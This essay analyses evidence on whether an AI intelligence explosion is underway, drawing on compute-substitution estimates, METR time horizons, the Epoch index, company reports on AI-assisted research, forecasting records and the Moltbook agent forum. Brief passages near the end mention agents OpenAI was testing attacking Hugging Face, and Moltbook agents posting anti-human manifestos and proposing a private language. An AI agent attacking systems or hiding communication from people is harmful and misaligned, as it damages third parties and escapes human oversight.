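If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and each further 1% increase in researchers raises it by a smaller percentage than the last. After the hundredfold increase, another 1% adds 0.01% to research effort if σ is 0.5, but 0.94% if σ is 2.58. The explosion condition in the previous section depends on this percentage, so a loop that meets the condition at first can later fail it. A large one-off gain is still possible under a ceiling. If σ is 0.89, the hundredfold increase makes research effort seven times as large, even though computing power is technically a bottleneck.

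### What four AI companies bought

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ from the staff numbers, pay and computing power of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 yearly observations run from 2014 to 2024, when computing power was getting much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If researchers and computing power replace each other easily, companies should have responded by using far more computing power per employee. Computing power per employee rose by 2.58% for every 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing, which gives a σ of 2.58. At that value, a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

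The second estimate assumes that researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the best current ones. Those models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. With this adjustment, σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the economic model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that researchers and computing power can't substitute for each other, like left and right shoes.

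The two estimates differ because they are based on different prices for computing. In both, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If computing was getting cheaper, the growing share means companies were using it in place of researchers, but if the experiments they needed were getting more expensive, it means companies could not do without those experiments.

Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used for training. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, which is a serious problem for the second estimate. The first estimate falls to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. They call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the dividing line.

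Some evidence supports the second estimate. Cunningham and colleagues cite research showing that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones, so small experiments may miss much of what matters. But a company that can learn the same thing from an experiment a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many experiments on its chips. If that factor stays fixed, this only delays the bottleneck. To remove it, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

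Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. This would be expensive, so they also suggest using AI agents as the extra labour, or asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. In the formula above, doubling the researchers raises research effort by 47% if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is zero, so even a small trial could separate the two estimates. A small trial would be poor at detecting a σ of 0.5, which gives a 33% increase. Increasing the number of AI agents tenfold would distinguish that case much better.

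Repeating the trial with models of different sizes would test the assumption behind the second estimate. If the same progress takes proportionally more computing power on larger models, the assumption is right. Companies could also publish their yearly spending on experiments, which would replace the assumed one-third with real figures.

### Weak links

The same reasoning applies to the tasks within research. Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Such tasks are "weak links" because they limit output however well machines do everything else. He concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines do the vast majority of them.

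In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) looked for this pattern in American data. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do, but better machines for a fixed set of tasks add little to productivity growth. If businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would not have happened.

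In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of the future, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060. The results are preliminary, and the pair identified the tasks automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic". Both simulations take their pace of automation from history. They show that weak links can delay an explosion for decades at that pace, but AI might automate tasks much faster.

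Davidson, Halperin and colleagues base their reply on this in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Their earlier threshold, under which automating 13% of tasks everywhere is enough for explosive growth, assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks, which rules out weak links. They accept that weak links matter and would make the gains from adding AI workers trail off, but they argue that machines could overcome this drag by taking over the remaining tasks fast enough.

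*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates how much research would be limited by tasks that only people can do. Let h be the share of such tasks, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. If AI labour were unlimited and people concentrated on the tasks only they can do, research capacity could reach at most (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)) times what people achieve alone. When h is 5%, the limit is 20 times if σ is zero, as in Amdahl's law, but about 2,200 times if σ is 0.61, the paper's central value. At that central value, each halving of h raises the limit almost sixfold.

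The paper combines METR's time horizons with data on how long research and software tasks take people. It finds that each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the work that only people can do. At that rate, the human share shrinks about 3.5 times as fast as an explosion requires, although the 95% range runs from 0.6 to 8.2. An explosion also requires the cost of running AI labour to fall quickly enough, and the paper's central estimate for that fall is only 1.07 times the required rate. Both conditions hold in 49% of 200,000 simulations, but the paper warns that this is not the probability of an explosion.

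The method assumes that a model able to do one ten-hour task can do every task of ten hours or less. This is doubtful for the tasks Jones has in mind, since a model that can complete a week-long programming task may still be unable to choose the right hypothesis, which may take an expert five minutes. The calculation also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

AI might also find ways around tasks it cannot do. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug companies, which got around Western research bottlenecks in the 1990s by inventing much cheaper manufacturing processes. But this took them years of trials and regulatory work.

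### Chips, data, time, laboratories and pauses

The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to Epoch AI figures that Davidson and colleagues quote. Local opposition is a growing obstacle to building more. In the United States, it led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and Cunningham and colleagues put cancellations over three years at $85 billion. They also expect that electricity and capital could become limits. At the current pace, the stock of computing power would grow about 380-fold in five years, and companies would have to finance that growth before they knew whether customers would pay. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei as saying that he could not buy $1 trillion of computing a year in 2027, because overestimating growth even slightly would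 mean bankruptcy.

A halt in chip supply would slow progress a great deal but might not stop it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons. If the stock of chips stopped growing and software kept improving at its current rate, their doubling time would rise from a little over four months to about nine. It would rise further if software research also depends on having more chips.

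Researchers disagree about how much progress in algorithms depends on data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one argument that most of the progress credited to algorithms comes from improvements in data, and another that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data. Companies can filter their existing text only once, but they can keep producing new exercises for models, and AI can help design them. Data is therefore more likely to run short where answers are slow or expensive to check. Companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is getting scarcer.

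Long training runs and experiments limit speed in a different way. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a fixed lag of a few years between research effort and technological progress would delay a surge but not cancel it. That is true of a lag that occurs once, but training runs recur in every generation. They therefore set a minimum time for each round, which keeps growth finite in Ord's analysis.

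A shortage of chemistry and biology laboratories would not stop the software loop, because improving AI software does not require them. But it could keep faster AI progress from leading to equally fast progress in medicine or materials. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* models research with a weight of 0.7 on thinking and an elasticity of substitution of 1 between thinking and other inputs. Under those assumptions, a hundredfold increase in thinking would raise research effort 25-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weight, the gain would be only about threefold. Experiments on living cells still have to wait for the cells to grow, even if AI systems run the equipment.

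Companies can also slow progress deliberately. A single pause delays it, but some of the lost time may be recovered. If the stock of chips kept doubling every seven months, a six-month pause would end with 1.8 times as much computing power. A rule that each new model must pass three months of testing before it may help build its successor would limit speed more, because it would delay every generation of models. If only one company pauses, that might do little to slow the field, because its rivals can continue and even openly available models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Governments could impose a pause on everyone. Cunningham and colleagues have given political barriers more weight since the Trump administration reacted to Anthropic's Mythos model after a period of little interference.

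### How to tell whether a shortage binds

In their note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill consider shortages of data and computing power and do not find overwhelming evidence for any of them. Better evidence would come from measuring how progress responds as AI research labour multiplies. Progress would barely speed up if a shortage were holding it back, and would otherwise speed up by far more than growth in the other inputs could explain. Investigators would have to compare progress over at least one full development cycle and allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

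Spending could give an earlier sign, because an input that is hard to replace takes a growing share of the budget as the others become plentiful. In the example with 100 times as many researchers, computing power for experiments would make up 99% of the value of research inputs if σ is 0.5, but only 6% if it is 2.58. A company limited by experiments should therefore move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. OpenAI has recently moved them the other way, which is mild evidence that experiments are not yet the main limit.

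The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is also some evidence against a tight bottleneck, though it would be stronger evidence if the company's computing power for experiments had stayed constant.

Comparing the gains from successive increases in research labour can help show whether a shortage will limit progress later, which a single speed-up cannot. With σ at 0.89, the first tenfold increase in researchers multiplies research effort by 2.9 and the second by 2.5, whereas with σ at 2.58 the multiples are 4.6 and 7.7. Shrinking gains would therefore be an early warning of a bottleneck, even while progress was still speeding up.

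## What the record of AI progress shows so far

Feedback would speed AI progress up and shortages would slow it down, so the measured pace reflects both. Two public series, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, go back far enough to be useful. Both sped up in 2024, but whether either has sped up again since is much less clear.

### METR's time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. METR pays specialists, mostly in software, to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the last step is to fit a logistic curve that predicts success from task length. It can be written as

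chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a half-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour one.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can mark the answers.

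*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend, using models released up to November 2025.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
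| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling times shrink down each column, but because the periods overlap, either continuing acceleration or a single trend break could produce this pattern. Suppose the horizon doubled every 240 days until the end of 2023 and every 89 days after that. The average doubling time up to November 2025 would be 164 days counted from 2019, 114 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates, since the new set alone shortened the most recent doubling time by 20 days for largely the same models. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one.

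On 20 November 2026 METR published results from a third set, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (110 days). That is no faster than the 89 days in the January table. The rate can also be estimated from two models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, and reaching 40 hours by early September 2026 requires 2.9 doublings of about 97 days each. But METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, so the doubling time could be from 74 to 165 days, even before allowing for the change of tasks. The record therefore fits one break around 2024 followed by steady exponential growth, but growth could have sped up or slowed moderately since then.

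*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, put growth at about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards success, and that they could not continue to do so once such training took up a sizable share of their computing power. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by November.

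### Why long horizons are hard to measure

In May 2026 METR warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable when measured with its second set of tasks. Only 31 of those tasks were eight hours or longer, and METR had measured how long people took on just five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The best models also failed too few tasks for METR to locate the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time.

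With b at 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would solve 83% of eight-hour tasks and 71% of 16-hour ones. An agent with an 80-hour horizon would solve 91% and 83%. The difference is about three of the 31 long tasks, so a few faulty tasks could double or halve the estimate. Using longer tasks reduces this problem for a while, but at the present rate, models will complete month-long tasks about eight months after they complete week-long ones, and paying people to spend a month on a test is expensive.

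METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also covers work that cannot be graded automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, was not surprised by the weak results and said that much more work of this kind was needed. Research includes choosing what to test and judging whether an argument holds, so a model with a week-long time horizon in programming cannot necessarily do a week of a researcher's work.

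### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Few models have been tested on all the benchmarks that Epoch AI's index combines, so their scores are hard to compare directly, like those of exam candidates who sat different papers. Epoch therefore estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, choosing the values that best predict the actual scores. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

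In an analysis of data up to late 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. In a newer analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, it found a steady rise of 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year.

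Reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole break. In the same data, the best models without reasoning gained 1.4 points in the 13 months to April 2024 and 10 points in the next 11 months, so their progress sped up too. But the early scores are uncertain by about four points either way.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested which curve best describes AI progress. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability, including a single straight line, separate lines for models with and without reasoning, and a hyperbola. They fitted each curve only to the earlier models, checked how well it predicted the next six months, then added a model and repeated the test. This guards against favoring a curve that matches the past well only because it is flexible.

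Two separate lines gave the best predictions for the index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score, though several accelerating curves did almost as well on each. A single line predicted best on the fourth measure, a programming test called WeirdML that allows five attempts and no outside tools, so that measure showed no acceleration. The comparison, which uses data up to April 2026, therefore favours a single break on the first three measures but does not rule out continued acceleration.

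The later data are inconclusive because the answer depends on where they are split. The next table includes only models that set a new record on the index, starting with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024.

| Dividing point and end point | Points a year before | Points a year after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 14.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) to Claude Fable 5 | 12.8 | 18.2 |
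| GPT-5 Pro to 1 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5 still the record | 12.8 | 13.5 |

Moving the dividing point by two months changes the result from steady progress to a 1.4-fold acceleration, and adding data from a quiet summer nearly removes that acceleration. An effect this sensitive to the choice of dates is too small to count as evidence for a second break across the field.

The change is clearer in Anthropic's models. On Epoch AI's scale, its public models improved by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025 and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026. That is a 1.7-fold speed-up, close to METR's estimate of 1.9, which also counts unreleased models. But Anthropic began the second period three points behind GPT-5 and ended it with the highest score. A company that is catching up can use ideas its rivals have already found, so its speed-up may overstate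 progress at the frontier. OpenAI began that second period in the lead and has sped up less. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач (2026)*, a Russian news report, gives OpenAI's internal figure as 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

### Why a steady pace is weak evidence of feedback

On the scale that Cunningham and colleagues use, a gain of fourteen points a year means that training efficiency and computing power together grow almost ninefold a year. Developers have achieved this pace with inputs that also grow very quickly. The stock of AI computing power has more than tripled every year, and research effort has roughly tripled. Some people nevertheless take the pace as a sign that AI is already improving itself.

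In the model from the section on feedback, each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^β times as much research as the last. If research inputs grow at a constant rate g, the growth rate of efficiency eventually settles at

g / (β − f)

where f is the strength of AI's contribution to research effort, as long as f is below β. With β at 1, inputs that triple every year and no feedback at all, efficiency triples every year. If f is 0.3, efficiency grows 4.8-fold a year. Both cases give a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so a steady pace cannot show whether there is any feedback. There are two ways to find out. Progress could hold its pace after the inputs stopped growing so fast, or it could speed up while they grew as before.

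METR looked for the second pattern at Anthropic and attributed most of the speed-up it found to AI. But Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR saw no shortage of data, computing power or ideas that would stop progress within a year. It has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

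Steady overall progress can also hide large changes in where it comes from. In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for its models, which measure pretraining, the first stage of development, in which a model learns to predict text. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each fragment of text that came next, so lower is better. In Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the figures barely change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, nearly three years later, and then improve sharply from GPT-5.3 to GPT-6.2. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models gained 27 points on Epoch AI's index, so nearly all of that gain must have come from later stages of training and from reasoning. If pretraining has now started to contribute again, progress could speed up for a while without any feedback. Toby Ord suspects that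 the shape of the curve is partly due to how log-perplexity was measured, and OpenAI concedes that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

### What the companies report about AI doing AI research

Most evidence about AI's share of AI research comes from the companies that sell the models.

| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's AI research work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Anthropic, with its own models as raters |
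| Productivity of Anthropic staff with the best internal model | About 12 times | The staff, in informal polls |
| Pace of Anthropic's progress since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| Success of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours | 23% in March 2026, 46% in October | OpenAI |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% in March, 35% in October | OpenAI |
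| AI tokens used per OpenAI researcher | 124 times the earlier level | OpenAI |
| Experiments at OpenAI | 1.6 times the earlier level | OpenAI |

The measures that rose most are the least informative about the speed of research. At OpenAI, the number of tokens rose 124-fold while the number of experiments rose 1.6-fold. Even if AI caused the entire increase in experiments, each 1% increase in tokens produced only about 0.1% more experiments. Research produces more than experiments, and better-chosen experiments could be worth more, but the figures are consistent with research being limited by something other than AI labour.

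By Amdahl's law, even if Claude did Anthropic's 26% share of the work instantly, research would run at most 1.35 times as fast. The share is rising quickly, and Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data to near-full automation by the end of 2027. This assumes the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude has already taken on.

Staff estimates are the weakest evidence in the table. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the twelvefold figure is double what employees had reported a few months earlier with another model. METR gave these polls very little weight, because staff put little effort into their answers and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. A twelvefold gain on about half of the work, with no gain on the rest, would produce METR's figure of 1.9. METR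 (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May 2026 for its small sample, framing and coarse questions. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

Code output has a similar problem. Writing about the rise in Anthropic's code output, Thomas Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argues that if each result required fixed amounts of code and other work, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double their code output. Much larger increases mean that people are using code more freely, for instance to test ideas they would once have skipped, and the extra code is probably worth less than the rest.

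OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more informative because it separates kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI also asked research staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If output is proportional to headcount, that answer implies that agents raise output by about two-thirds, far below twelvefold. The researchers credited people with most of the core ideas in GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one pretraining specialist said an agent had suggested important ones.

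### Benchmarks against real work

Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the working week that METR measured, and the implied doubling time is about five months, compared with METR's 3.6. These estimates are rough because each curve is fitted to only two points, and OpenAI warns that staff may have handed over different tasks as the models improved. If those tasks were harder, the true growth was faster.

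Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives this gap much more weight. He had already argued that the feedback loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. Here he compares forecasts with OpenAI's data on tasks that agents complete 80% of the time, and finds that the horizon on real work grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. He is right that a benchmark horizon should not stand in for real research. His conclusion about growth is less secure, because the data cover four months at one company and the mix of tasks changed. Agents also improved rapidly on real work when measured at a 50% success rate.

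Kirgis and colleagues reported a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished machine-learning papers, so that the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The papers' own authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results, and a repeat of one case with an OpenAI model ended in much the same way. This agrees with METR's finding that judgement lags behind programming. But two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both cases a quarter of the time. Authors may also prefer answers that resemble their own.

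### Whether Anthropic has passed its own threshold

Anthropic's criterion for a dramatic acceleration is that AI has caused a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In August 2026 the company found that this had not happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November, writing that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

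METR's central figures imply that AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold, just short of a doubling. METR would not be surprised if the true total were 1.3 or 3, so Anthropic could be well below or well above its threshold of a sustained doubling. It is also hard to establish after one year that a speedup is sustained.

Outsiders cannot check the estimate because Anthropic removed from a report of about 100 pages most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the cuts by saying the details would show other developers how to go faster. He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and promises Anthropic's own analysis. His reason is plausible, but the cuts leave the best evidence for feedback dependent on one evaluator's judgement.

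### Mathematics that others have checked

The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are the most striking items in the record, and their value as evidence depends on who has checked them. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's earlier claim, produced by a large swarm of agents, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. OpenAI warned that those without such proofs could contain errors.

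A Lean proof removes nearly all doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. For an ordinary proof, specialists have to read the whole argument, which can take months or years for a famous problem. November's claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis should therefore be treated as weak evidence until that work is done. The verified results already show that AI can produce large amounts of new mathematics.

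The mathematical results show less about acceleration. Reinforcement learning works best in fields where a program can check answers, and mathematics is one of them, so one would expect AI to be furthest ahead there. A count of theorems also has no fixed unit, because 700 minor results may be worth less than one major one. To measure the pace of progress, mathematicians would have to list problems in advance, grade them by difficulty, and record when AI solved the problems in each grade.

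### Are forecasts failing more often?

If Vinge was right that the future becomes unpredictable, forecasts should become less and less accurate. The best test uses questions fixed in advance. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and superforecasters about 10%. In 2026 the institute concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

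Other forecasts have missed in both directions:

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A time horizon of eight hours was a serious possibility by August 2025 | About 2.3 hours, so too fast |
| Models would reach a seven-minute horizon without written reasoning by 2028 | Probably 15–40 minutes in September 2026, so too slow |
| AI would speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, so probably too slow |

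The first of these comes from Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, and he had seen reasonable arguments that this would bring a very large jump. When it did not, he became more cautious, and his next forecast, the third in the table, was too low. Ordinary forecasting errors often follow this pattern. The second forecast missed by more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested how hard a problem the model can solve without writing out its reasoning, and even the low end of the estimate, eight minutes, passed the 2028 figure more than a year early. But the model scored near the top of what the test can measure, so the size of the miss is uncertain.

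The same forecast can also look too slow on one measure and too fast on another. Mowshowitz thinks METR's findings put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*, while Naam finds OpenAI's real work far behind it. Forecasts of AI's performance on tasks with checkable results have mostly been too low, while forecasts of its usefulness in messy work have a more mixed record. Forecasters can correct this tendency to guess too low on one kind of task, and it falls short of the general unpredictability that Vinge described.

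Simple extrapolation has worked well since 2024. It predicts scores, not particular abilities, and Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's perplexity chart that nobody had foreseen which capabilities would appear at which level. But anyone can check the pace of progress against Epoch AI's straight-line forecast, which puts the best score on the index at 170 on 1 January 2027, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. If progress since June 2026 were twice as fast as before, the score would be about 178.

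## What happens when many AI agents are put in contact

Epoch AI's index and METR's time horizons score one model at a time, so both would miss an ability that appears only when many agents exchange messages. People who saw contact between agents as a sign of the singularity relied mostly on two events in 2026. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January, and in July agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face.

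### Four questions

Four questions help to decide whether activity among agents is a sign of a singularity:

1. Did the agents act, or did people act through them?
2. Did the group do something its members could not have done alone?
3. Did its gains accumulate, so that later work started from a higher level?
4. Did the agents help to build better AI?

The question about building better AI bears most directly on an intelligence explosion, because in Good's argument growth comes from machines that design better machines. Agents could found a religion or break into a company without helping to improve AI. In Burtsev's model, these activities add nothing to the recursive reproduction number because none of the gain reaches a successor system. Agents that follow instructions from OpenAI's researchers are therefore better evidence about feedback than many independent agents discussing philosophy.

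The other three questions matter more for one of Vinge's routes to a singularity, in which a large network of computers and their users "wakes up" as a superhuman entity. Human involvement would not count against this route, since people are part of the network, but the network would have to do things that neither the people nor the computers could do separately.

### Moltbook's first week

Matt Schlicht, the head of Octane AI, opened Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, in late January 2026. He had built most of it with help from his AI assistant, according to The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents*. The site works like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities, but people may only watch. To join, an owner tells an agent to read a file of instructions. Most agents used OpenClaw, a program that runs on the owner's device and can manage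 files and send messages. An OpenClaw agent checks the site every few hours and decides whether to post.

Hindustan Times' *AI agents, Moltys, on Moltbook are reacting to humans* put the number of agents on Moltbook at more than 152,000 within days. One agent complained that humans were taking screenshots of its conversations, another offered its owner for sale, and a third published a manifesto calling for a purge of humanity. Agents also proposed a language only they would use and founded "Crustafarianism", a religion about lobsters and moulting.

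Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity." According to Mediafax's *Meta achiziționează Moltbook pentru a accelera dezvoltarea agenților AI*, Sam Altman thought the site might be a fad but saw promise in the technology behind it.

The site soon reported more than 1.4 million agents, but this figure counted registrations, and one program could register any number of times. The security researcher Gal Nagli said he had created 500,000 accounts with a single agent, according to Afisha Daily's *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found that anyone could access the site's database, which showed about 17,000 human owners behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 each. Only 55,932 accounts posted or commented in the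 first two weeks, according to Ning Li's *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026).

### Who was posting

The unsecured database also let people post under the name of any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site. One early analysis of 47,000 posts concluded that it was "fundamentally ambiguous" whether people or AI had written them.

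Ning Li of Tsinghua University tried to resolve the ambiguity using the timing of posts. An agent on a fixed schedule should post at regular intervals, while people prompt agents at irregular times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours, which have the same average, give about 1.4.

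Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15% scored below 0.5, which Ning Li took as a sign of autonomy. Another 55% scored above 1, which suggested human prompting, and 30% fell in between.

Irregular timing is weak evidence of human prompting, though. An agent that visits every four hours and posts at random on a quarter of its visits would score about 0.87 even if nobody ever prompted it. The security breach also took the site offline for 44 hours. If the calculation included that gap as one of 20 intervals, an agent that otherwise posted exactly every four hours would score about 1.45, which could put it in the human group. Regular timing doesn't prove independence either, because an owner can schedule posts and dictate their subject.

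Ning Li used the shutdown as the main check on the method. Every agent needed new login credentials afterwards, and 88% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, which is consistent with people operating them. But Ning Li also writes that scheduled agents came back before their owners did. The dates are also inconsistent, because the restart date given in the paper, 3 February, would make the shutdown last 68 hours. The 55% figure is therefore a rough estimate, but the breach and the fake screenshots are enough to show that people heavily influenced what the public saw.

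Ning Li also searched for the first post on each of six themes that made headlines. Posts on consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency started with irregular accounts, and the anti-human manifestos started with an account in the middle group. The phrase "my human" came from the site's instructions, and the origin of the secret language was unclear. No theme started with a clearly regular account. But since only 15% of accounts were regular, four accounts picked at random would include no regular one about half the time.

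All six themes became rarer after the shutdown. Anti-human posts fell sevenfold, which Ning Li attributes to people no longer promoting them. But the phrase "my human" fell almost fourfold, more than Crustafarianism did, even though the site had suggested it. Some of the decline may be because the themes went out of fashion.

The owner of the agent behind Crustafarianism said the agent invented the religion while he slept. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence for a singularity, because language models learn from a lot of science fiction and internet humour and can imitate both.

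### Whether the agents influenced one another

If contact between agents produced something new, it should have changed how they behaved. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for such changes in 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments made between the site's launch and 8 February. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, to measure how similar any two posts were.

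In one test, researchers examined whether agents learned from votes. They took each agent's posts ten at a time, picked out the most and least popular 30%, and checked whether the agent's next ten posts were closer to its popular ones. The next posts were not closer, and the result was the same when the researchers shuffled the votes at random, so votes had no detectable effect.

Another test compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts were no more similar to the post it had commented on than to posts it had ignored.

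The researchers also looked for leaders. They ranked agents each day by how much attention they received, giving more weight to attention from prominent agents. A few agents stood out each day, but not the same ones from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking the community to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real accounts or posts.

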